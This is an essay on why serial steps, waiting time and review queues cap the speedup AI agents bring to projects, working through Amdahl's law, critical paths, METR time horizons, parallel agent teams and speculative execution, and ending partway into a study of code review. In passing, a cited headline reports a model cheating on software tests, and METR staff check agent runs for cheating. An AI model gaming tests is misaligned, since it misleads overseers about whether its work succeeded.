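# How serial steps and waiting time limit the speedup from AI agents

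## What decides how long a task takes?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, such as a terminal or a browser, and returns the results. This lets the model carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents work faster than people, and anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies. Some well-known forecasts conclude that whole fields will speed up accordingly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, envisions hundreds of millions of agents compressing a decade of research into a year. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, an AI company, envisions a century of biological progress in a decade. Both forecasts amount to a tenfold speedup in calendar time, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) takes them as a starting point.

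A faster worker shortens only the part of a task spent working. Bread still has to rise, and a permit application can wait a month before anybody spends twenty minutes on it. How much sooner a project ends when its workers speed up depends on the share of its time spent working. That share varies enormously between fields, but the time saved is calculated the same way in all of them.

### Labour and waiting

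Elapsed time, or cycle time, is the calendar time from the start of a task to its finish. Labour time is the time a person or an agent spends working on the task. Waiting time is elapsed time in which the task cannot advance until something runs or arrives, or somebody decides. The same hour can count as either labour or waiting time, depending on whose task it is. An hour that a manager spends reading a proposal is labour time for the manager and waiting time for the team that sent it.

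The essay *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding* gives a kitchen example. A recipe calls for 15 minutes of chopping vegetables and 45 minutes of roasting them. If the cook buys pre-cut vegetables, preparation takes only the one minute needed to tip them onto a pan. Preparation is fifteen times faster, but dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60.

The roast, like a drug trial or an overnight suite of software tests, is a process that has to run. Adding labour doesn't shorten the wait, but it may be possible to use a different process, or a shorter one whose answer is still good enough to act on.

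Other waits come from queues for scarce resources, such as a laboratory instrument or a computing cluster. A sample may wait a week for ten minutes on an instrument. Adding instruments would shorten the wait. Moving the sample up the queue would too, but someone else would then wait longer.

Often the task is waiting for another person's decision, such as a manager's sign-off, a code review, or a customer's answer to an email. The decision may take very little time to make, but days go by because the person is busy with other things or doesn't want to be responsible for approving it.

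Sometimes a rule sets the date or the length of the wait, as with a thirty-day notice, a public comment period or a committee that meets once a quarter. Even a willing official with nothing else to do cannot shorten the wait unless somebody changes the rule.

Delays tend to have several causes. A three-day approval might consist of ten minutes of judgement, two days in an inbox and a wait for Thursday's meeting. It helps to identify each cause separately, because reading the request sooner would not bring the meeting forward.

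How long a task takes also depends a good deal on when it counts as finished. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a hardware engineer who asks an AI assistant to remove a timing bottleneck from a chip design. Within minutes the assistant produces plausible design code, a test and an explanation, and the original tests pass. If the task ends there, it was nearly all labour and was done very quickly. But the change may have altered how the circuit behaves on reset, and the work isn't finished until a responsible reviewer can accept it. Wang therefore separates the time to construct a candidate from the time to establish the case for accepting it, and both from the time a physical commitment takes, such as making the chip and seeing whether it works.

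Wang proposes measuring the time to an accepted change, which seems right. The proposal also explains why vendors can report large speedups that customers have trouble finding in their schedules. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, has reported a speedup of up to 50 times in one selected workflow that ends at validated design code. Wang points out that this figure does not measure how much sooner a chip is delivered.

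### A project of 25 days

Suppose a team wants to test a new product feature. Somebody specifies it, somebody builds it, a manager approves the trial, the trial runs for two weeks, and somebody analyses the results. Each step has a serial dependency on the one before, meaning it cannot start until that one has produced its result.

| Step | Kind of time | Days | Days with an agent ten times faster |
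|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Labour | 2 | 0.2 |
| Build | Labour | 5 | 0.5 |
| Await approval | Waiting | 3 | 3 |
| Run the trial | Waiting | 14 | 14 |
| Analyse | Labour | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 25 | 17.8 |

Of the 25 days, 8 are labour and 17 are waiting. If an agent ten times faster takes over all the labour, the 8 days shrink to 0.8, but the waiting time stays the same. The project then takes 17.8 days, a speedup of 1.4 times. Even an infinitely fast agent would only bring it down to 17 days, a speedup of 1.47 times, so making the agent more than ten times faster saves less than one more day.

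A tenfold speedup is a rough but plausible figure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. This is largely because agents take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and needing to look up less. METR does not give an exact multiple because the time varies greatly with the company running the model and the agent's setup.

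If the analysis also needs a report template, which takes six days to write, somebody can write it while the trial runs. The trial begins after day 10 and ends after day 24, so the template is ready after day 16, eight days before the analysis needs it. The project now contains 14 days of labour instead of 8, but it still takes 25 days. If an agent writes the template in 0.6 days, the team saves 5.4 days of labour, which may be worth good money, but the project ends on the same date.

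This is because the template is not on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project. The critical path sets the shortest time in which the project can finish. Work off the path has slack, which is how long it can be delayed without delaying the project. The template has eight days of slack.

A different chain can become the longest, however. If the template had taken 20 days, it would have outlasted the trial, and the project would have taken 31 days. An agent that wrote this template ten times faster would save 18 days of labour but shorten the project by only 6 days, to 25, because the trial would then be the longer chain again.

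### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967. A program that runs on many processors still has parts that must run on one processor at a time, and those parts limit how much the extra processors help. The same formula fits the 25-day project.

Let *f* be the share of the old elapsed time that the agent speeds up, and let *s* be the factor by which it does so. In the example *f* is 8/25, or 0.32. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as it did before. The labour shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s*. The new elapsed time, as a fraction of the old, is therefore (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, and the overall speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new:

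S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With *f* = 0.32 and *s* = 10, the speedup is 1/(0.68 + 0.032), or 1.40, as in the table of steps. As *s* grows without limit, *f*/*s* goes to zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.47 in this example.

| Share of elapsed time that the agent speeds up (f) | Agent 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (the 25-day project) | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
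| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Whether the agent is ten or a hundred times faster hardly matters in the top rows of the table, but it matters a lot in the bottom rows, and so does a small error in *f*. Someone who thinks a process is 99% labour when it is really 95% will expect a fiftyfold speedup from agents that are a hundred times faster, and will get about seventeenfold.

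The ceiling also applies to forecasts of a decade's research in a year. Research can go ten times faster only if at least nine-tenths of the original elapsed time was labour that agents can speed up, or if the waits shrink too. Amodei grants that some waits won't shrink and, as Liang notes, names the physical world and "human societal factors" as sources of delay that intelligence cannot compress.

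Only labour on the critical path counts towards *f*, so a value taken from a timesheet can be too high. In the version of the project with the six-day template, people log 14 days of labour over 25 days of elapsed time. A manager who sets *f* to 14/25 will expect an agent that works ten times as fast to double the speed of the project, but the project will go only 1.4 times as fast.

Liang correctly remarks that Amdahl's law is just algebra on a definition, so nobody is going to refute it. But people can misapply it, because any of its assumptions can fail. It assumes that the waits stay fixed, that the steps run one after another and that the task itself does not change.

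Agents can make waits longer or shorter. If they turn out more work, the queue for whoever has to check it can grow. But a good agent could also prepare the file so well that the manager approves it in one day instead of three, or design a trial that gives a clear answer in seven days instead of fourteen. With both of those improvements and tenfold faster labour, the project would take 8.8 days instead of 25, a speedup of 2.8, and most of the time saved would come from the shorter waits. The agents' effect on waits is the most important thing Amdahl's law leaves out. A critic who cites the law to show that agents cannot speed something up is assuming that they won't change the waits, and would have to justify that assumption separately.

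Some steps can overlap, as the template showed. A team might also start building before it has finished specifying, at the risk of building the wrong thing. The days in the table then no longer add up to the elapsed time.

The last assumption is that the agent does the same task as the person did, equally well. According to the essay on agentic coding, language models write bugs quickly as well as code, which can mean more trips round the development cycle. If the trial in the 25-day project fails because of a fault in the build, the tenfold faster agent needs only 0.6 days to rebuild the feature and analyse the results again, but the second approval and the second trial take another 17. The project then takes 35.4 days, ten days longer than the slow team would need if its first attempt succeeded. If two in five of the fast builds failed in this way and none of the slow ones did, the average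 time saved would fall almost to zero.

By the same calculation, agents can also save time if they are more careful than people. Where waits are long, avoiding a failed trial saves much more time than working faster. An agent that worked at human speed but spared the team a failed trial would save 23 days, compared with 7.2 days for the tenfold faster agent in the table.

Liang's own model applies the formula to a different bottleneck, the decisions an agent cannot settle from what it already knows about the person's wishes. It treats a task as a long series of decisions, and the share that a human has to make takes the place of 1 − *f*. Better agents make that share smaller, but on Liang's assumptions the human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the share reaches zero. The model leaves out the delays from laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval, such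 as the years that drug trials would still take even if an agent designed the perfect candidate in seconds. Liang treats these delays as an addition to the human effort.

### More work in the same time

The computer scientist John Gustafson gave the standard reply to Amdahl in 1988. He argued that people who get a faster computer usually run a bigger problem rather than finish the old one sooner. Liang applies this idea to agents, arguing that a firm uses them to take on more routine problems in the same time, without necessarily finishing the old ones any sooner.

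If the 25-day project keeps its schedule but takes on more work, its 8 days of labour, at ten times the old speed, can cover what used to take 80. The team can specify the feature in far more detail, build it with more care and analyse the results more thoroughly. The old team would have needed 97 days for a project of that size, 80 of labour and 17 of waiting, so the speedup is 3.9 by Gustafson's method, compared with 1.4 by Amdahl's formula. Both figures are correct, but Amdahl's applies when someone wants the same result sooner, and Gustafson's when they want a bigger result in the same time.

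Throughput, the number of tasks finished per unit of time, can rise even if each task takes as long as before. A worker on the 25-day project has nothing to do on it for 17 days and can spend them on other projects. If each project needs 8 days of labour, the worker can finish one every 8 days by keeping about three under way. An agent ten times faster can finish one every 0.8 days by keeping about 22 under way. This raises throughput tenfold, but each project still takes 17.8 days.

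This requires a manager who can consider 22 proposals at once, somewhere to run 22 trials, and 22 worthwhile projects that don't depend on each other's results. A firm that meets these conditions can get ten times as many answers a month but still wait nearly as long as before for any particular one. People who talk about agents making an organisation "ten times faster" often confuse the number of answers per month with the time each one takes.

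### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known chart of AI progress plots METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled human needs for the task. The chart's vertical axis is therefore in units of time, but it doesn't show how fast projects will go.

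To find an agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't use the time the agent took. The result also doesn't show how long an agent can run unattended, although people often interpret it that way.

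Those human hours are nearly all labour. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success that a program can check, so nobody doing them has to wait for an approval or a customer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most workplaces are different, because tasks there connect to other tasks and frequently require dealing with other people or the outside world. In terms of Amdahl's law, METR's tasks have an *f* close to 1 by design. That is reasonable in a test of skill, but it means the horizon can't be used to estimate how much of a real project is spent waiting.

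A longer horizon can still shorten a project by letting agents take over more of the labour. The figures here assume an eight-hour working day and, generously, that an agent succeeds at every task within its horizon. With a horizon of 8 hours, the tenfold faster agent can do the analysis, which cuts the 25-day project to 24.1 days. At 16 hours it can also write the specification, and the project takes 22.3 days. At 40 hours it can do the build too, which cuts the project to 17.8 days, and even a one-year horizon would not shorten it further.

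In early September 2026, the newest entry on METR's tracker was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks were that long.

METR has since tried to widen the test with newer evaluations, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs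 useful. This is a reason to doubt that agents will speed up all 8 days of labour in the 25-day project equally, since the build looks easier to hand over than the specification.

The horizon is a rough measure even of labour. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

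Horizons may be far shorter inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, against 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI estimate includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap probably exists because METR measures a task by how long it takes a capable newcomer, and an employee who knows the code may need a tenth of that time. Naam thinks the gap is too wide for this to be the full explanation. If he is right, agents can so far do less of the work in a real project than the chart suggests, even without counting waiting time.

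METR's own evaluations show how much waiting there can be. To measure one model, METR launches about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory should all finish in roughly a day. But the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

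## What can many agents working at once do about steps that depend on each other?

METR can launch a thousand agent runs together because no run needs another's result. In most projects, some steps depend on others. Agents must build a feature before they can test it, however many agents there are. Extra agents can still help in four ways. They can split a step into independent parts, try many options at once, start the next step based on a guess about the current one's result, or work on other projects during a wait. The first three can make a single task finish sooner, while the last only raises throughput.

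### Splitting the work

In a typical agent team, a main agent divides the job, hands the parts to subagents and assembles their results. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the team's elapsed time depends on its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, while its cost is the sum over all agents. A team can therefore cost ten times as much as one agent and finish only a little sooner.

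*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures the critical path of research teams in steps, where a step is one use of a tool, such as a web search. The count includes all the main agent's steps plus, for each batch of subagents working at the same time, the steps of the subagent that took the most. If the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out three subagents that take 5, 6 and 30, the team takes 51 steps in total, but its critical path is 40 steps. Dividing the subagents' work among more agents would shorten that path only if it split the 30-step job.

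People often express a team's speedup as its total work divided by its critical path, here 51/40, or about 1.3. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses a similar ratio, the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the elapsed time. Unnecessary work inflates such ratios. If a fourth subagent repeats the 30-step job, the total rises to 81 steps and the measured speedup to 2.0, although the task takes just as long. *From Delegation to Coordination* warns of this and reports the speedup together with the answer's quality, the critical path and the total amount of text processed.

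Even when the parts are the same size, some agents will be slow by chance, and the team has to wait for the slowest. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest. One die averages 3.5, but the highest of three averages 4.96.

Splitting also creates work that a single agent would not have had. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, report that existing agent teams often run slower than one agent doing everything in turn, and they blame two costs. Subagents have to rediscover what the main agent already knows, such as earlier decisions. Someone then has to reconcile the results, because agents that cannot see each other's work choose different names, formats and designs. Splitting saves time only when

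slowest part + rediscovery + reconciling < sum of all the parts

If a task has three parts that take 40, 30 and 20 minutes, one agent needs 90 minutes to finish it. Three agents working at once would ideally need 40, but 15 minutes of rediscovery and 20 minutes of reconciling their work bring the total to 75. If those two overheads added up to more than 50 minutes, the three agents would be slower than one.

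To reduce these overheads, Lin and colleagues' system starts each subagent as a copy of the main agent's session, and the main agent writes down shared conventions before the split. The system also estimates both sides of the inequality and splits the work only when the expected gain is large enough. The estimates are in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, because models' estimates of time tend to reflect how long a person would need. Lin and colleagues measured an average speedup of 2.6 times over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on nine tasks. Their method suits jobs that are mostly writing, because token counts leave out the time spent waiting for tools.

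### A large job that split well

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 he had agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 50 agent workflows translated 535,496 lines of code and got the new version to pass its tests in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

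The job was unusually easy to split among agents. Each of the 1,448 Zig files already specified what its Rust counterpart had to do, so an agent could translate one file without waiting for the others. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig version. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working with Claude, Anthropic's model, on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. The guide settled many questions that the agents would otherwise have answered inconsistently.

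The agents still got in each other's way. Two minutes into the full run, they were undoing one another's changes with commands that affected shared files. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so at the peak 64 agents shared four copies. The disk was also a bottleneck, and one slow search could freeze it for minutes.

Inside each phase the agents worked in parallel, but the phases had to follow one another. The agents had to write the new code before they could make it compile, and it had to compile before they could test it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors, some 16,000 by Sumner's count, took about 12 hours. Passing the full tests on six kinds of machine took about six of the 11 days, from the first test run on 8 May to the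 run that passed on all six on 14 May, just before the merge. Windows was the last to pass, on 11 May, but failures kept recurring.

In a post on Bun's website, Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Cutting a year to 11 days is a 33-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if at least 97% of the year would have been labour that agents can speed up. This is believable for translating a working program whose tests are already written, but I would not expect it where people still have to find out what to build.

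The figure also depends on counting the job as finished on 14 May, when Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version. Eleven rounds of security review and repairs to 19 known faults introduced by the translation followed, and the new version had still not been fully released as of 8 July. A translation by hand would also have needed time for review and repairs. The new version works in practice. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

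### Trying many options in one round

Some steps depend on each other because the result of one test shows which test to run next. For example, an engineer might be looking for the right one of 64 settings, ordered from lowest to highest. A test at any point in the range shows whether the right setting lies above or below that point. A round consists of choosing tests, running them and reading the results before choosing more.

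With one test per round, the engineer tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it, so narrowing 64 candidates to one takes six rounds. Three tests per round, at the quarter points, leave a quarter of the range each time, so the candidates shrink to 16, 4 and 1 in three rounds. Seven tests per round leave an eighth each time, which takes two rounds. With 63 tests, the engineer can check every boundary between neighbouring settings in a single round.

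| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 6 |

In general, running *k* tests at once cuts the range into *k* + 1 pieces and leaves only one to search. Apart from rounding, the search is therefore log₂(*k* + 1) times as fast as with one test per round, so a speedup of *S* requires 2^*S* − 1 tests at once.

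The number of tests grows so fast because an engineer who runs tests at the same time has to choose them before seeing any of their results. An engineer who waits for the first result knows which half to search next. Skipping that wait means running the follow-up test for both halves, and one of the two will be useless. Saving another round means running follow-ups for all four quarters as well. Each round saved doubles the number of possible follow-ups, but an engineer who waited for each result would run only one of them. That engineer would have skipped 57 of the 63 tests in the last row.

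Parallel testing speeds up a search much more when results don't show where to look next. If the settings have no order and each test shows only whether one setting is right, the search can take 63 rounds with one test per round but at most 9 with seven tests per round, a full sevenfold speedup.

A better experimental design can also remove the dependency. Suppose exactly one of 64 water samples is contaminated. A chemist can number the samples in binary, from 000000 to 111111, and pour a little of every sample whose first digit is 1 into one pool, then do the same for each of the other five digits. The six pools can all be tested at once, and each result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number: 1 if the pool is contaminated, 0 if it isn't. An agent that thinks of such a design can save more time than dozens of extra agents. Phil Trammell's growth model of research includes methods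 for dividing and recombining work, which he calls parallelization technology.

### Several short attempts or one long one

With a limit of 48 tests, one agent could run them all in a single long search, or four copies could run 12 each. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) proves that in its three search tasks, splitting the tests cannot beat the best possible single search. One agent could test every point the copies test and find the same best point.

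Real models searched far worse than the best possible search would. In one task, a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. Models often found a low hill and spent their remaining tests around it. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 31% of the maximum score with a single search of 48 tests, and 74% when four copies ran 12 tests each and kept the best result. Splitting the tests among two to four copies lowered the score in only 8 of 90 comparisons, across ten model configurations and three tasks.

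JafariRaviz and colleagues also work out when splitting the budget should help. If a search with budget *x* succeeds with probability *q*(*x*), then the chance that at least one of *p* separate searches succeeds, each with budget *x*/*p*, is 1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))^*p*. They assume that *q*(*x*) = *cx*^α with α between 0 and 1, which means that extra budget brings diminishing returns. Under this assumption, splitting helps only below a certain budget.

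With α = ½, for example, a quarter of the budget gives half the chance of success. If a search with a 10% chance is split into four, each has a 5% chance, and at least one succeeds 18.5% of the time. But if a search with a 95% chance is split into four, each has a 47.5% chance, and the overall chance falls to 92.4%. Many short attempts are best for problems where any single attempt will probably fail.

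The formula assumes that a short attempt has some chance of succeeding. If a solution needs 20 results, each building on the last, an attempt limited to 12 tests will fail no matter how many copies try. When short attempts can succeed, running them in parallel also saves elapsed time, since four simultaneous searches of 12 tests take about a quarter as long as one search of 48.

Better single searches would reduce the advantage of running several copies at once. When JafariRaviz and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, regular summaries of what it had already tried, its single-search score on the hidden curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62, close to the 0.66 it got with four copies.

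### Why copies have the same ideas

Copies of one model have the same training, so when they receive the same question they draw their ideas from the same distribution and often repeat the most likely one. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem start with one obvious idea and the rest are spread evenly over nine others. Four independent copies will then try 2.8 different ideas on average. About fifty of a hundred copies will start with the obvious one.

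A shared log of what each agent has tried can prevent repeated work, but it can also cause repetition, because agents that read about a promising early result may all abandon their own ideas to pursue it. Assigning roles that give each agent different instructions and background knowledge makes the agents likely to start from different ideas.

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies with teams of four agents that wrote kernels, small programs for graphics chips. It compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared their experience, and agents that shared experience and also had specialised roles. The score was the finished kernel's running time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, attempted four kernels each, and seven of the eight combinations of model and kernel produced working kernels.

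Agents that shared experience and had roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven cases, beating independent agents by 1.9% to 27.5%. Agents that only shared experience beat independent agents in five cases and did worse in two. On one kernel, Luna's independent agents reached a runtime of 11.9 milliseconds, those that only shared experience reached 15.6, and those that also had roles reached 10.5.

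This system shares information selectively. Each entry records what an agent observed, under what conditions, and what remains uncertain. A leader agent can pass a well-supported finding to anyone who might use it, but can pass an unsolved problem to only one agent besides the one that found it. This limit keeps the whole team from working on the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, match the computing power the teams used or measure how varied the agents' ideas were. The roles may have helped simply because they came with useful knowledge. The experiment also measured kernel quality after a fixed time, and a team that produces a better kernel in an hour would not necessarily reach a given quality much sooner.

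### Starting on a guess

When a result is slow to arrive, an agent can guess it, start the next step at once, and discard that step's work if the guess proves wrong. Computer processors have long done this with program instructions, a technique called speculative execution.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, tested guessing ahead in chess between two AI players. While GPT-5 reasoned at length about a move, a faster version of the same model guessed three likely moves, and the opponent began working out a reply to each. When the real move matched a guess, the opponent had already started on its reply. One of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and play took 19.5% less time.

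The saving is much smaller than the share of right guesses, partly because the method looks only one step ahead. After a right guess, two steps overlap, but then the agent has to start afresh. If every step takes one hour, a guess takes *g* hours and the chance of a right guess is *p*, each fresh start completes 1 + *p* steps on average in 1 + *pg* hours. The share of time saved is therefore

*p*(1 − *g*) / (1 + *p*)

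If guesses are instant and as accurate as in the chess case, the saving is 35%. Even perfect, instant guesses would save at most 50%, the same limit that Ye and colleagues derive. The saving is smaller if guesses take time or steps differ in length.

With three guesses at every fresh start, the agents begin four steps for every 1.55 they keep, so they use about 2.6 times as much computing if they finish every step they begin.

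Guessing several steps ahead raises the possible saving to *p*(1 − *g*), according to Ye and colleagues. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu and Kundu (2026) had a small, fast model guess several steps ahead of a larger one. This cut the time by 18.6% on a test of telecoms customer service and by 44.9% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks on AppWorld.

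Whether a guess is worth making depends on what a wrong one costs. Let *V* be the value of finishing sooner and *C* the cost of the work thrown away after a wrong guess. A right guess adds no cost, because somebody had to do the step anyway. Guessing pays on average when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*)

Suppose a two-week trial will decide which of several designs goes into a second two-week trial, which costs $10,000. If finishing two weeks sooner is worth $30,000, the team should start the second trial immediately with any design that has more than a 25% chance of winning. If finishing sooner is worth only $5,000, the chance must be above 67%. Drug developers make a similar bet when they overlap trial phases.

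Cheap agent labour lowers *C*, so less likely guesses become worth acting on. But if the next step is itself labour, a fast agent can finish it quickly anyway, so starting it early saves little time. Most of the possible time savings come from starting long waits early, such as trials, but faster agents do not make a trial any cheaper.

Some wrong guesses also take time to undo. If undoing one delays the project by *u* days and a right guess saves *w* days, guessing saves time on average only when *p*, the chance of a right guess, exceeds *u*/(*u* + *w*). Other steps, such as placing an order, may be impossible to undo. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore lets an agent start early only on actions that read information, such as database queries, and counts a guess as right only if every detail matches. *TomasuLLM* (2026) runs guessed actions in a private copy of the agent's files and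 reveals the results in the proper order once the real agent has confirmed them. *AOSpec* (2026) also isolates guessed actions and excludes any whose effects it cannot isolate. Emails to customers and instructions to factories would be excluded, so these systems can do little about many of the longest waits in business.

An agent can act on a guess when a wrong one would do little harm. Ye and colleagues had one model adjust a setting of the Linux operating system every second while a slower one took 10 to 15 seconds to make each decision. The slow model's decisions overwrote the fast model's guesses. Together they found the best setting in about 13 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for the slow model alone, and at less than a tenth of the cost. The guesses helped so much because each one produced a measurement that the slow model could learn from.

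### Working on something else

An agent that has launched a trial and has no useful guess about the outcome can turn to another project. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the research system in *AGON* on this principle. Groups of agents develop ideas, proposals, experiments and papers for many projects at once. Over three months, the system ran thousands of cycles of work in more than ten fields. Sun and colleagues rightly describe the benefit as higher throughput. But a single project can take longer than it would alone, because it may have to wait for computers or reviewers that are busy with another.

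Switching projects is easier for agents than for people. AGON keeps each project's history, decisions and failures in files, so an agent can pick up the work without remembering it. The harder problem is deciding which projects should advance, which results need criticism and which lines of work to drop. Sun and colleagues gave these decisions to a dispatcher agent, which ran for a month without human intervention. They left people to judge which results matter, and that work grows with the number of projects.

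Higher throughput brings a goal closer when the projects are alternative ways to reach it. Take the 25-day project that an agent has cut to 17.8 days, and suppose each new feature has a one-in-ten chance of success. A team that tries one feature at a time will need 178 days on average to find one that works. If it runs 22 trials at once, it has a 90% chance of finding one within 17.8 days, even though no single project is faster.

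## Why has software delivery sped up less than coding?

A team that runs 22 projects at once needs someone to judge 22 results. In a software company, much of that work falls to code reviewers. A developer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the program's main version. Another developer reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. The team then merges the change and eventually releases it to users. Agents have made writing changes much faster, so reviewers receive them faster than before, but people still do much of the reviewing.

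### The queue in front of a reviewer

Suppose changes arrive at random moments and one reviewer deals with them in order. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average turnaround *W*, from a change's arrival to the end of its review, is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of changes the reviewer could handle in a day of constant work, and arrivals are the average number that come in per day. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10 changes a day, the formula gives these results:

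| Changes arriving per day | Average turnaround | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

In every row, a review takes a tenth of a day's work, and the rest of the turnaround is waiting. The wait climbs steeply because changes arrive unevenly. After a busy morning, the reviewer can catch up only in spare time, and they have a quarter as much of it at 9.5 changes a day as at 8.

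The last column follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. This holds for almost any queue that isn't growing, whatever order the items are handled in. If a team has 40 open changes and merges 8 a day, it can calculate that each change stays open for five days on average, without timing any of them.

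When agents write code faster, each change can take longer to finish. If a team submits 8 changes a day, and each takes one day to write and half a day to review, a change is ready after 1.5 days. If agents cut the writing to a tenth of a day and the team then submits 9.5 changes a day, review time rises to 2 days because more changes are waiting. Each change then takes 2.1 days, which is 40% longer than before, although the team produces 19% more.

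Agents can also lower the reviewer's capacity, for instance by writing longer changes. At 8 arrivals a day, a drop in capacity from 10 to 9 doubles the turnaround. Corrections also lengthen it, because a change that the reviewer sends back has to rejoin the queue. If a share *r* of reviews end in a return, a change spends a total of 1/(capacity × (1 − *r*) − arrivals) days in review, excluding the time its author needs to correct it. With a capacity of 10 and 7 new changes a day, that is half a day when 10% of reviews end in a return and a whole day when 20% do.

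Real review queues differ from this model, which assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive independently, review lengths that vary a great deal, and rates that stay steady for a long time. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait before a review would halve, and the turnaround at 9.5 arrivals a day would be just over one day. Turnaround would be longer if agents submitted changes in bursts. Two reviewers with separate queues of eight changes a day would each have a turnaround of 0.5 days. Sharing one queue of 16 would cut that to 0.28 days, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog.

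When a queue gets long, reviewers also start to skim, managers assign more reviewers, and authors hold work back. The formula is therefore poor at predicting how long a given team will wait. It is more useful as a warning that when reviewers are already busy, a small rise in output can cause a large delay. If work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, the backlog grows until somebody changes something.

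### How much more software do agents produce?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company over 28 months, up to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

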